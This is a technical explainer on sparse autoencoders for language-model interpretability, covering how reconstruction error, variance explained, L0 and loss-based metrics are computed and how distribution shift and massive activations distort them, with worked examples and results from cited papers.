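# Evaluation metrics for sparse autoencoders and how they behave under distribution shift

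## What a sparse autoencoder is and what counts as a shift in its data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one to make those states readable. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The activation carries what the model has computed about the text so far, but its individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable.

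Researchers usually judge an SAE by a few metrics. Reconstruction error and variance explained compare the SAE's reconstruction of an activation with the original. L0 is the average number of directions the SAE uses per activation. Delta loss measures how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Published values nearly always come from text similar to the SAE's training text. On other data, some metrics can improve while others get worse, and it is then unclear which to rely on.

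### Why researchers decompose activations

Studying neurons one at a time, the simplest way to study a network, mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and knowing that one is active reveals little about what the model is representing.

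The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network represents more features (concepts or properties that the model itself represents) than it has neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, but when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because sparse features are seldom present together.

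Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition thus depends on the statistics of the data. Elhage and colleagues point out that if more features are present at once than superposition allows for, their interference adds up and several different combinations of features could have produced the same activation. Text with an unusual number of features present at once should therefore be harder to decompose, no matter how good the SAE is.

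Superposition is better established in toy networks than in large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis in large language models, and notes that methods like SAEs can recover interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron that must predict the next token from four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. There is still reason to decompose activations, because a polysemantic neuron is hard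 to interpret whatever the cause. But nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against.

### One activation through the encoder and decoder

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and one of these will serve as the example. The activation *x* is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The SAE has 32,768 latents, the units of its hidden layer, and each latent has its own direction in the space of activations. Two equations describe the whole device:

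$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a row of learned weights for each latent and adds a bias, which gives 32,768 scores. The activation function σ then sets most of the scores to zero and lets the rest through. The result is the sparse code *f(x)*, a list of 32,768 entries of which about 50 are not zero. The decoder turns this code back into an activation by multiplying each latent's direction by that latent's entry in the code, summing the results and adding a second bias. The output $\hat{x}$ again has 4,096 numbers, and its difference from *x* is the SAE's reconstruction error.

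The set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Many papers call the latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a similar release for Google's Gemma 2 models, distinguishes latents from features because a learned direction may not match anything the model represents. This distinction matters when judging which features an SAE lacks.

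Older methods of dictionary learning run a new search for the best code for each input, which is too slow for the billions of activations involved here. Bricken and colleagues also avoided these methods because a strong search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder instead computes the code in one pass through fixed, trained weights. A bad reconstruction of an unfamiliar activation can therefore mean either that the dictionary lacks the right direction or that the encoder failed to select a direction that is there.

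### Why accuracy and sparsity pull against each other

In its original form the training objective, which the SAE's weights are adjusted to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{H}}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries in the code, weighted by the coefficient λ. Training also keeps each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry in the code and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the code any sparser.

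Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct every activation exactly, on any data, by using two latents for each of the *n* coordinates of the activation, one for each direction along the axis. It would explain nothing, because it would only copy the neurons. The penalty prevents this by adding to the loss for each active latent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) observes that, for the best dictionary of a given size, better reconstruction requires more active latents. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high λ discards information, while a low λ leaves too many latents active for the code to be interpretable.

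The objective is an average over $\mathcal{H}$, the distribution of activations that the model produces over a large body of text. Training therefore balances accuracy against sparsity only for activations from that distribution.

### Whether the number of active latents is fixed or free

The L1 penalty is known to shrink every latent's activation, so active latents come out weaker than they should and reconstruction gets worse. Several newer designs avoid this. For interpreting an SAE's metrics on new data, the most important difference between designs is whether the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

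| Design | Which latents stay active | Number active on one input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Those with a positive score; the penalty makes such scores rare | Free |
| TopK | Those with the *K* highest scores on that input | Fixed at *K* |
| BatchTopK | In training, those with the *n* × *K* highest scores across a batch of *n* inputs; in use, those whose score passes one common threshold | Free (training fixes only the batch average) |
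| JumpReLU | Those whose score passes the latent's own learned threshold | Free |

The same change in the data can raise the number of active latents in one SAE and the error in another. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, and each latent's score is one of them. On the activation (2.0, 0.5), an SAE with a threshold of 0.6 keeps the first latent and drops the second, for a squared error of 0.25. A TopK SAE with *K* = 1 does the same. If the data change and the activation becomes (1.5, 1.2), the threshold SAE keeps both latents, so its count rises to two and its error falls to zero. The TopK SAE still keeps only the first, so its count stays at one and its error rises to 1.44.

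In practice, when an SAE's number of active latents isn't fixed, it varies widely between inputs. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE used anywhere from one latent to more than 80 per input. The inputs with very few were activations on the token that marks the start of a text, where the model has nothing to represent yet.

An SAE labelled TopK does not always activate the same number of latents on every input. He et al. trained their TopK SAEs with that rule, then replaced it with a threshold chosen so that *K* latents would be active on average over the training distribution.

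### Three sources of shift

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs differs from that in training, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and their labels differs. An SAE has no labels and its inputs are activations, so distribution shift for an SAE is a difference between the activations it was trained on and those it is run on. An activation depends on the text, the token's position in the text and the model's weights, so a change in any of these can cause a shift.

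**The input text may differ from the training text** in domain, language or format. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs on text they describe as predominantly English, then tested them on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. Delta loss was worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and best on a set of generated mathematics problems. They suggest the mathematics result may be due to how formulaic such text is. Unfamiliar text is therefore not always harder to reconstruct. In chat data, the fixed tokens that introduce a user's message produce activations with much larger norms than ordinary tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues left them out when they trained SAEs on a chat model.

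**Different positions or context lengths.** A token late in a long document has more preceding text than any token in a short one, which may affect its activation. Training contexts are often short. Bussmann and colleagues cut their texts to 128 tokens, and He and colleagues cut theirs to 1,024. When He and colleagues ran their SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each, reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55, whereas a strict TopK rule would have kept it at 50. Position also has an effect within the training length. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was close to zero on the first token or so and rose steeply over the next few. Two evaluations on the same kind of text can therefore disagree just because one used shorter excerpts.

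An SAE's data can shift when the model itself changes. Developers fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions, and researchers often reuse the base model's SAEs on the result. Lieberum and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B. On responses written by the instruction-tuned model, the base model's SAEs raised the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model itself. Pruning, which deletes a model's less important weights to reduce the computation needed to run it, changes the activations even when the text stays the same. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's released SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model. Removing the half of the weights smallest in magnitude raised the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain from 0.011 to 0.077 and lowered L0 from 11.4 to 4.5. Wanda, a different pruning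 method, also removed 50% of the weights but raised the share to only 0.024 and barely changed L0. The effect on the SAE evidently depends on more than the number of weights altered.

In practice, the model and the text tend to change together. He et al. tested their base-model SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with real chat histories, which changed both at once, so a single score from the test does not show how much each change contributed. They contrast this with earlier work at Anthropic, which trained SAEs on general text run through an already instruction-tuned model and then applied them to chat. In that case, only the text changed.

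### General training text and specialised use

Few people who use an SAE train their own. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, and used over a fifth of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Researchers release such collections so that others can use the SAEs to study their own questions, which often concern a narrower range of text than the training data. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), for instance, uses SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages, to forecast how well language models will transfer from one domain to another.

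*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) criticises this practice. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and the paper argues that training on broad data uses them mostly for the most common patterns, leaving few for the fine distinctions of a specialised field. Its evidence comes from only one domain, medical text, where SAEs trained on that domain alone learned more specific and more interpretable latents than those in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The training objective gives some reason to expect the same in other domains, because it is an average over the corpus, and a latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely lowers that average.

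The usual evaluation would not reveal the gap. He and colleagues computed their main metrics on 50 million tokens of held-out text from the training distribution. Lieberum and colleagues did the same unless they state otherwise, and they add that there is no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably. Held-out text guards against an SAE that has merely memorised its training examples. But a concept that was too rare to get a latent in training is just as rare in the held-out sample, so the missing latent barely affects the score.

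## What each metric computes and how a change of data moves it

An SAE's weights do not change after training, so if a metric changes on new data, it is because the activations are different. For most metrics, the activations determine both how well the SAE reconstructs and the baseline that the reconstruction is compared with, such as the variance of the data or the model's own prediction loss. A score can therefore rise or fall when only the baseline has changed.

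### Reconstruction error and cosine similarity

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

Some papers also divide MSE by the number of coordinates, which makes the values much smaller but changes nothing else. MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing how long the activations are. If a new corpus doubled the length of every activation and the reconstructions doubled too, MSE would quadruple even though the relative error stayed the same. MSE also weighs all directions equally, so an error in a direction that the model's later layers barely use counts as much as an equal error in a direction that determines the next token.

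Cosine similarity removes the dependence on length:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert_2\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2}\right]$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when every reconstruction points in the same direction as its input, whatever its length, so it does not measure the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives a minimal example, an SAE with a single latent *f* whose correct value is 1 and a penalty coefficient λ of 1. The training loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is smallest at *f* = ½. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, but cosine similarity is still 1.

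Two other measures do detect shrinkage. Shu and colleagues list the L2 ratio, which compares the length of the reconstruction with that of the original. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the relative reconstruction bias γ, defined so that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest possible MSE. Solving for it gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[x \cdot \hat{x}]}$$

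An unbiased SAE has a γ of 1, and the one-latent example has a γ of ½.

High cosine similarities also tend to overstate reconstruction quality. Even after the best rescaling, a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of *c* misses a share 1 − *c*² of the activation's squared length, so a similarity of 0.9 leaves 19% missing. Activations also often share a large component. Suppose every activation in a corpus has a squared length of 300 and the mean activation has a squared length of 260. An SAE that produced the mean on every token would have an average cosine similarity of √(260/300), or about 0.93, without distinguishing between tokens.

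### Several quantities share the name "variance explained"

Variance explained is meant to correct for that common component. With μ for the mean activation, the usual definitions are

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{V}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{V}$$

V is the error of a constant guess, μ. An SAE that outputs μ on every token has a variance explained of 0, a perfect SAE scores 1, and one that does worse than the constant scores below 0. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one minus variance explained, and it shows changes more clearly when variance explained is close to 1. In the pruning experiment on Gemma 3 1B, variance explained fell from 0.989 to 0.923, while FVU grew sevenfold. Neither metric depends on whether the latents are interpretable or whether the model uses the part of the activation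 that the SAE misses.

The definition leaves open which data supply the mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, normalise MSE by the error of always predicting the mean activation. On held-out text from the training distribution, the training mean and the evaluation mean are nearly the same, and the choice hardly matters. On shifted data it can matter a great deal. For any constant guess *c*,

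$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - c\rVert_2^2 = V + \lVert \mu - c\rVert_2^2$$

where V and μ come from the evaluation data. The denominator is smallest when *c* is the evaluation mean, and grows with the squared distance between *c* and that mean. Some papers use no mean at all, which amounts to setting *c* to zero. The formula that He and colleagues print for explained variance is of this kind: it divides the squared error by the squared norm of the activation.

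A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. An SAE has an error of 12 on a new corpus. The activations have a variance of 40 about their own mean, which is at a squared distance of 40 from the training mean, and their mean squared norm is 300.

| Constant guess in the denominator | Denominator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the new data | 40 | 1 − 12/40 = 0.70 |
| Mean of the training data | 40 + 40 = 80 | 1 − 12/80 = 0.85 |
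| Zero (squared norm) | 300 | 1 − 12/300 = 0.96 |

All three scores describe the same reconstructions. The 0.70 measures how well the SAE captures the differences between tokens within the new corpus, which is usually what a researcher studying that corpus wants to know. The 0.85 also reflects how well the SAE captures the difference between the new corpus as a whole and the training text, which can be useful too. The 0.96 is high largely because the SAE reproduces a component that nearly every activation contains.

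The squared-norm score can be high even when no latent activates and the SAE outputs only its decoder bias. If this bias equals the training mean, the error on the new corpus is 80, and the score is −1.00 against the new mean, 0 against the training mean and 0.73 against zero. If a paper reported only the last number, the SAE would appear to explain almost three quarters of the variance.

The numerator varies as well. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the variance of the error instead of its mean square:

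$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}$$

Here *j* runs over the coordinates of the activation. A constant offset, meaning an error that is the same on every token, drops out of this formula. This makes little difference on the training distribution, because training can remove a constant offset by adjusting the decoder bias, but new data can introduce another. If a constant offset accounts for 4 of the 12 units of error in the example, the formula gives 1 − 8/40 = 0.80 instead of 0.70. If it accounts for all 12, the formula gives the maximum score of 1.

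Different definitions of explained variance also give different values in real measurements. Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, rescaling each activation so that its squared norm equals its number of coordinates. For a TopK SAE with 128 active latents, they report an explained variance of 0.656 and an MSE of 0.294. If that MSE is an average per coordinate, as its size suggests, the squared-norm formula would give 1 − 0.294, or 0.706, a modest difference of five percentage points without any distribution shift.

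He and colleagues give their formula for a single activation, and it can be extended to a corpus in two ways. One is to score each token and average the scores. The other is to add up the errors and the squared norms across tokens before dividing. Suppose one token has an error of 5 and a squared norm of 10, and another has an error of 10 and a squared norm of 1,000. Their separate scores are 0.50 and 0.99, which average to 0.745, while pooling gives 1 − 15/1,010, or 0.985. A few tokens with very large activation norms, such as those that introduce a user's message in chat data, can determine the pooled score.

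### Error and variance explained can move in opposite directions

Even with a single definition, MSE can improve while variance explained worsens, or the reverse. Suppose an SAE has an MSE of 20 on activations with a variance of 100, so it explains 0.80 of the variance. The following numbers are again illustrative, and all variances are about the evaluation mean.

Suppose an SAE has an MSE of 20 on data with a variance of 100, so its variance explained is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. If a new corpus raises the MSE to 28 and the variance to 160, the SAE is worse by MSE, but variance explained rises to 1 − 28/160 = 0.825. If another corpus lowers the MSE to 12 and the variance to 40, MSE improves, but variance explained drops to 1 − 12/40 = 0.70. In general, variance explained rises when the error changes by a smaller factor than the variance, as on the first corpus (1.4 against 1.6), and falls when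 the error changes by a larger factor, as on the second (0.6 against 0.4).

Both numbers are correct. On the first corpus, the SAE misses more of each activation in absolute terms but captures a larger share of the variation among activations. Formulaic text could plausibly produce the opposite pattern. Its activations resemble each other, so there is less variance to explain, and an SAE can fail to capture much of it while still having a small error.

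Variance explained still depends on the corpus after the activations are rescaled. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its coordinates, then scale it to length 1, before passing it to the SAE or computing any error. Since every activation then has length 1, the variance is 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is the mean of the rescaled activations. If the activations in a corpus point in similar directions, μ is long and the variance is small. An error of 0.1 gives a variance explained of 0.80 on a corpus where ‖μ‖² is 0.5, but 0.50 on a corpus where ‖μ‖² is 0.8.

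Comparing two corpora therefore requires the error and the variance as separate numbers, along with the mean used to compute the variance. The error and the variance are still totals over all directions, so a single direction with very high variance can dominate them.

### How L0 responds depends on the rule that selects latents

L0 is the average number of entries in the code that are not zero:

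$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, regardless of how strongly they activate, which latents they are or whether they mean anything. An SAE can have an L0 of 50 on two corpora even if no latent is active on both.

In the earlier two-number example, new data raised the L0 of a threshold SAE and left that of a TopK SAE unchanged. With a higher threshold, new data can also lower L0. The next example compares three SAEs that have the same latents, with mutually perpendicular directions. Each latent's score is the activation's component in its direction. The first, a TopK SAE, keeps the four highest scores. The second keeps every score above a threshold of 2, and the third keeps every score above 4. A familiar activation has four components of about 4.9 (the square root of 24) and four components of 1, for a total squared length of 100.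 All three SAEs keep the four large components and drop the small ones. The table gives the number of active latents and the squared error on this activation and on three altered ones.

| Activation | TopK, *k* = 4 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 active, error 4 | 4 active, error 4 | 4 active, error 4 |
| Same length, spread evenly over ten latents | 4 active, error 60 | 10 active, error 0 | 0 active, error 100 |
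| Familiar, 2.5 times as long | 4 active, error 25 | 8 active, error 0 | 4 active, error 25 |
| Familiar, half as long | 4 active, error 1 | 4 active, error 1 | 0 active, error 25 |

TopK always activates four latents, so any poor fit to the new data shows up entirely as reconstruction error, and L0 can't be used to detect distribution shift. Strictly, fewer than *k* latents can be active, because Gao and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, but they report that the *k* largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of *k*.

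With a threshold, L0 can rise or fall. The evenly spread activation has ten components of about 3.2 each, so L0 rises to ten if the threshold is 2 and falls to zero if it is 4. The same unfamiliar input can therefore raise L0 in one SAE and lower it in another that behaved identically on familiar data. Lengthening an activation also raises L0 by pushing weak components over the threshold, and shortening it lowers L0 by pulling strong components under, even though the activation's direction, and presumably its meaning, is unchanged.

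The threshold columns also cover most designs without an explicit threshold. In an SAE with ordinary ReLU units, a latent is active when its weighted sum plus its bias is above zero, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. The L1 penalty affects only training. The gated SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose determines whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, but they show that, with shared weights, this is equivalent to a threshold for each latent. The columns also cover BatchTopK SAEs in normal use, but if one were evaluated with the batch rule from training, the average L0 would equal *K* on any data, and its apparent stability would come from the rule.

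Preprocessing determines whether activation length has any effect. Gao et al. and Chaudhry et al. rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, so the cases in the last two rows of the table could not occur in their SAEs. He et al. multiply all activations by a single constant, calculated from the average length. Unusually long activations remain unusually long after this step, so they can still change L0.

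In the table, every extra latent reduces the error because the latents are perpendicular and their scores are exact. In real SAEs, extra latents can increase it. Gao and colleagues changed the number of active latents in SAEs already trained with TopK. Error kept falling slightly beyond the training value of *k*, then got substantially worse. Replacing TopK with a threshold gave the same results as long as L0 stayed below its training value, and worse results above it. Training on two values of *k* at once mostly removed the difference. These tests changed the selection rule and not the data, but they suggest that when new data push the L0 of a converted TopK SAE well above its usual value, the additional latents may add error.

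L0 on new data is hard to interpret without a measure of error such as FVU. If L0 rises while FVU stays low, the text may simply contain more features at once. If both rise, the SAE is probably combining many latents that fit poorly. A fall in L0 with low FVU is expected on simple text, but a fall with high FVU means the SAE has missed much of the activation.

Because L0 is an average over inputs, it also doesn't show how much of the dictionary is in use. Researchers measure this by counting dead latents, which never activate on a given sample. The count depends on the sample's size. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens, while He and colleagues use 100,000, a sample in which a latent for a rare concept may well not activate. A high share of dead latents is normal on a specialised corpus, since a latent for French grammar, for example, shouldn't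 activate on Python code.

### Prediction loss depends on the text and on the baseline

The remaining metrics test a reconstruction by its effect on the language model. The model's prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. Write ℓ(*x*) for this loss with the original activations, ℓ(*x̂*) for the loss when reconstructions replace them, and ℓ(0) for the loss when zeros replace them. Then

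$$\text{delta loss} = \ell(\hat{x}) - \ell(x), \qquad \text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\ell(\hat{x}) - \ell(x)}{\ell(0) - \ell(x)}$$

The raw loss ℓ(*x̂*) can't be compared between corpora, because some text is harder to predict whatever the SAE does. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on source code and 3.0 on poetry, and inserting an SAE raises these to 1.5 and 3.1. The raw loss is still lower on code, even though the SAE raised it five times as much there. Delta loss subtracts the model's loss without the SAE, which gives 0.5 for code and 0.1 for poetry.

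Subtraction does not make delta loss fully comparable, because errors in an activation affect some predictions less than others, for example when many clues make the next token obvious. He et al. found that one of their SAEs raised the loss by 0.162 in the base Llama model but by only 0.090 in the instruction-tuned model on chat data, at the same L0. They caution that the smaller increase doesn't mean the SAE fits the tuned model better, and suggest that the chat tasks are more robust to its errors.

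Delta loss also leaves out a good deal. It only registers the probability of the token that actually came next, and averaging lets improvements on some tokens cancel damage on others. An error can even lower the loss, if it happens to make the right token more likely. Many evaluations therefore add the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the replacement:

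$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)}\right]$$

*p*(*t*) is the original probability of token *t*, and *p̂*(*t*) is its probability with the SAE in place. KL is never negative. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token, expected delta loss and KL would be equal. On unfamiliar text the model's predictions may be poor, so the two can differ. KL still measures how much the SAE changed the predictions, while delta loss measures whether the change made them worse.

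MSE alone does not determine either measure. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relation between MSE and both measures when they varied the SAE's size and kept L0 fixed. The relation did not hold when they changed *k* after training, even though the text was the same, so it may not hold across corpora.

Loss recovered rescales delta loss so that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. But zeros are a very weak baseline. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model reads and adds to. Setting it to zero at every position deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, including which tokens are in the text, so the later layers can only make the same prediction everywhere. Almost any reconstruction does better than that, so almost any SAE gets a high score.

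Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place only matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. They prefer the second measure because it doesn't depend on replacing activations with zeros. It requires knowing how loss falls with training computation for the model family and text in question, which few researchers outside the large laboratories know.

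The percentage of loss recovered depends on the baseline as well as the SAE. Chaudhry and colleagues replace the activations with the mean of the batch instead of zeros. Suppose that the model's loss is 2.0, the SAE raises it by 0.2, zeros raise it to 12.0 and the mean raises it to 7.0. Loss recovered is then 98% against zeros and 96% against the mean. The percentage also depends on the text. If another corpus has a normal loss of 4.0 and a loss of 8.0 with zeros, the same delta loss of 0.2 gives only 95%, because the gap between those two losses is smaller. Any reported percentage should therefore be accompanied by delta loss and the two losses in the denominator.

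### A dictionary that scores perfectly and explains nothing

No combination of these metrics guarantees a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, an SAE with infinitely many latents and only one active at a time. Its latents fill the space of activations so densely that one of them matches any given activation exactly. MSE is then 0, variance explained is 1 under every definition, L0 is 1, delta loss is 0 and loss recovered is 100%. But the SAE has given every activation a separate label instead of decomposing it, so two sentences that share a topic, a language and a tone need not share a latent. Testing on unfamiliar data would not reveal this, because the latents are dense everywhere and the scores would be perfect on any corpus.

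Comparing SAEs at the same low L0 rules out those that merely copy the neurons, but not an infinitely wide dictionary, which has the lowest possible L0. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the MSE of SAEs with different widths. An SAE with more latents can reach a low error more easily, whether or not the additional latents correspond to anything in the model.

A finite dictionary can also score well for reasons unrelated to its coverage of the model's features. Chaudhry and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with one of their own design on Llama-3.1-8B, both with 131,072 latents and an L0 near 128. The TopK SAE explained more of the variance (0.656 against 0.469), even though 80.3% of its latents were dead, against 39.3% in the other SAE, and at least two of its latents pointed in practically the same direction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because Chaudhry and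 colleagues left out the auxiliary loss that normally keeps its latents alive. With such a loss, Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in their largest SAE.

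## Variance explained when one direction dominates the activations

In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction carries most of the variance of the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that its share ranged from about 70% to 99.9% across ten models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well has a high variance explained almost regardless of how it handles the rest of the activations. New data can also change the direction's share, which changes the score even if the SAE is as accurate as before.

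### How a few tokens supply nearly all the variance

The cause is a phenomenon called massive activations, where "activation" means a single number in the vector, not the whole vector. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a number as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four such numbers among the roughly 40,000 that a layer held for a short sentence. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These numbers always appeared in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The location varies between models. In GPT-2 only the first token has them, while in Mistral-7B they also appear on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

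These values contain almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the model performed as well as before, but when they replaced the values with zeros, its predictions collapsed. The model seems to use the values as constants that steer attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks of the network add these values and a few late blocks subtract them. Between those blocks, the values keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so together they form one direction.

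A rare value can dominate the variance if it is large enough. Suppose one token in 100 has an extra component of length 3,000 in a fixed direction, and the rest of the variance totals 4,000. The extra component contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or 89,100, which is 96% of the total. If only one token in 1,000 has it, the contribution drops to about 9,000 and the share to 69%.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. If one token's activation is long enough compared with the others, a single direction must account for most of the activations' total squared length, measured from zero. To test the cause, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the dominant direction did not form.

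### Separating the dominant direction from the rest

Delisle and Tan find the dominant direction with principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction with the most variance. Write *w* for its share. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, whose squared lengths add up to the whole. The variance splits in the same way, so

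$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Content fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error outside the first principal component (PC1) divided by the variance outside PC1. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, total FVU is about (1 − *w*) times content FVU, where *w* is PC1's share of the total variance.

To test the approximation, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. The SAEs used TopK with 64 active latents and had four times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The training data were 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models for which they report its accuracy. The table gives results for six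 of these models on held-out text from the same source.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

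The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. They have the lowest total FVU in the table, 180 times smaller than that of the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, but also the highest content FVU.

Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, PC1 held 96% of the variance, and SAEs with a total FVU of 0.013 had a content FVU of 0.34. Papers on vision SAEs also rely on the total score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses explained variance as its primary measure of reconstruction and reports 0.9978. This would be an excellent reconstruction if PC1 held only a few percent of the variance, but if PC1 held 99%, the SAE could be missing 22% of the remaining variance.

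The size of the effect varies between collections of released SAEs. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU on Wikipedia text and found medians between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's later release for the Gemma 3 models, the median was 2.1. One Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the middle of Gemma 3 1B had a total FVU of 0.124 and a content FVU of 0.274. The ratio also varies somewhat between layers, and for Gemma Scope it reached 1.56 at a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B.

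### The score can fall when only the share changes

The figures below for distribution shift are inferred from the identity rather than measured, and they assume that the SAE still reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly.

| Case | PC1's share | Content FVU | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.97 | 0.20 | 99.4% |
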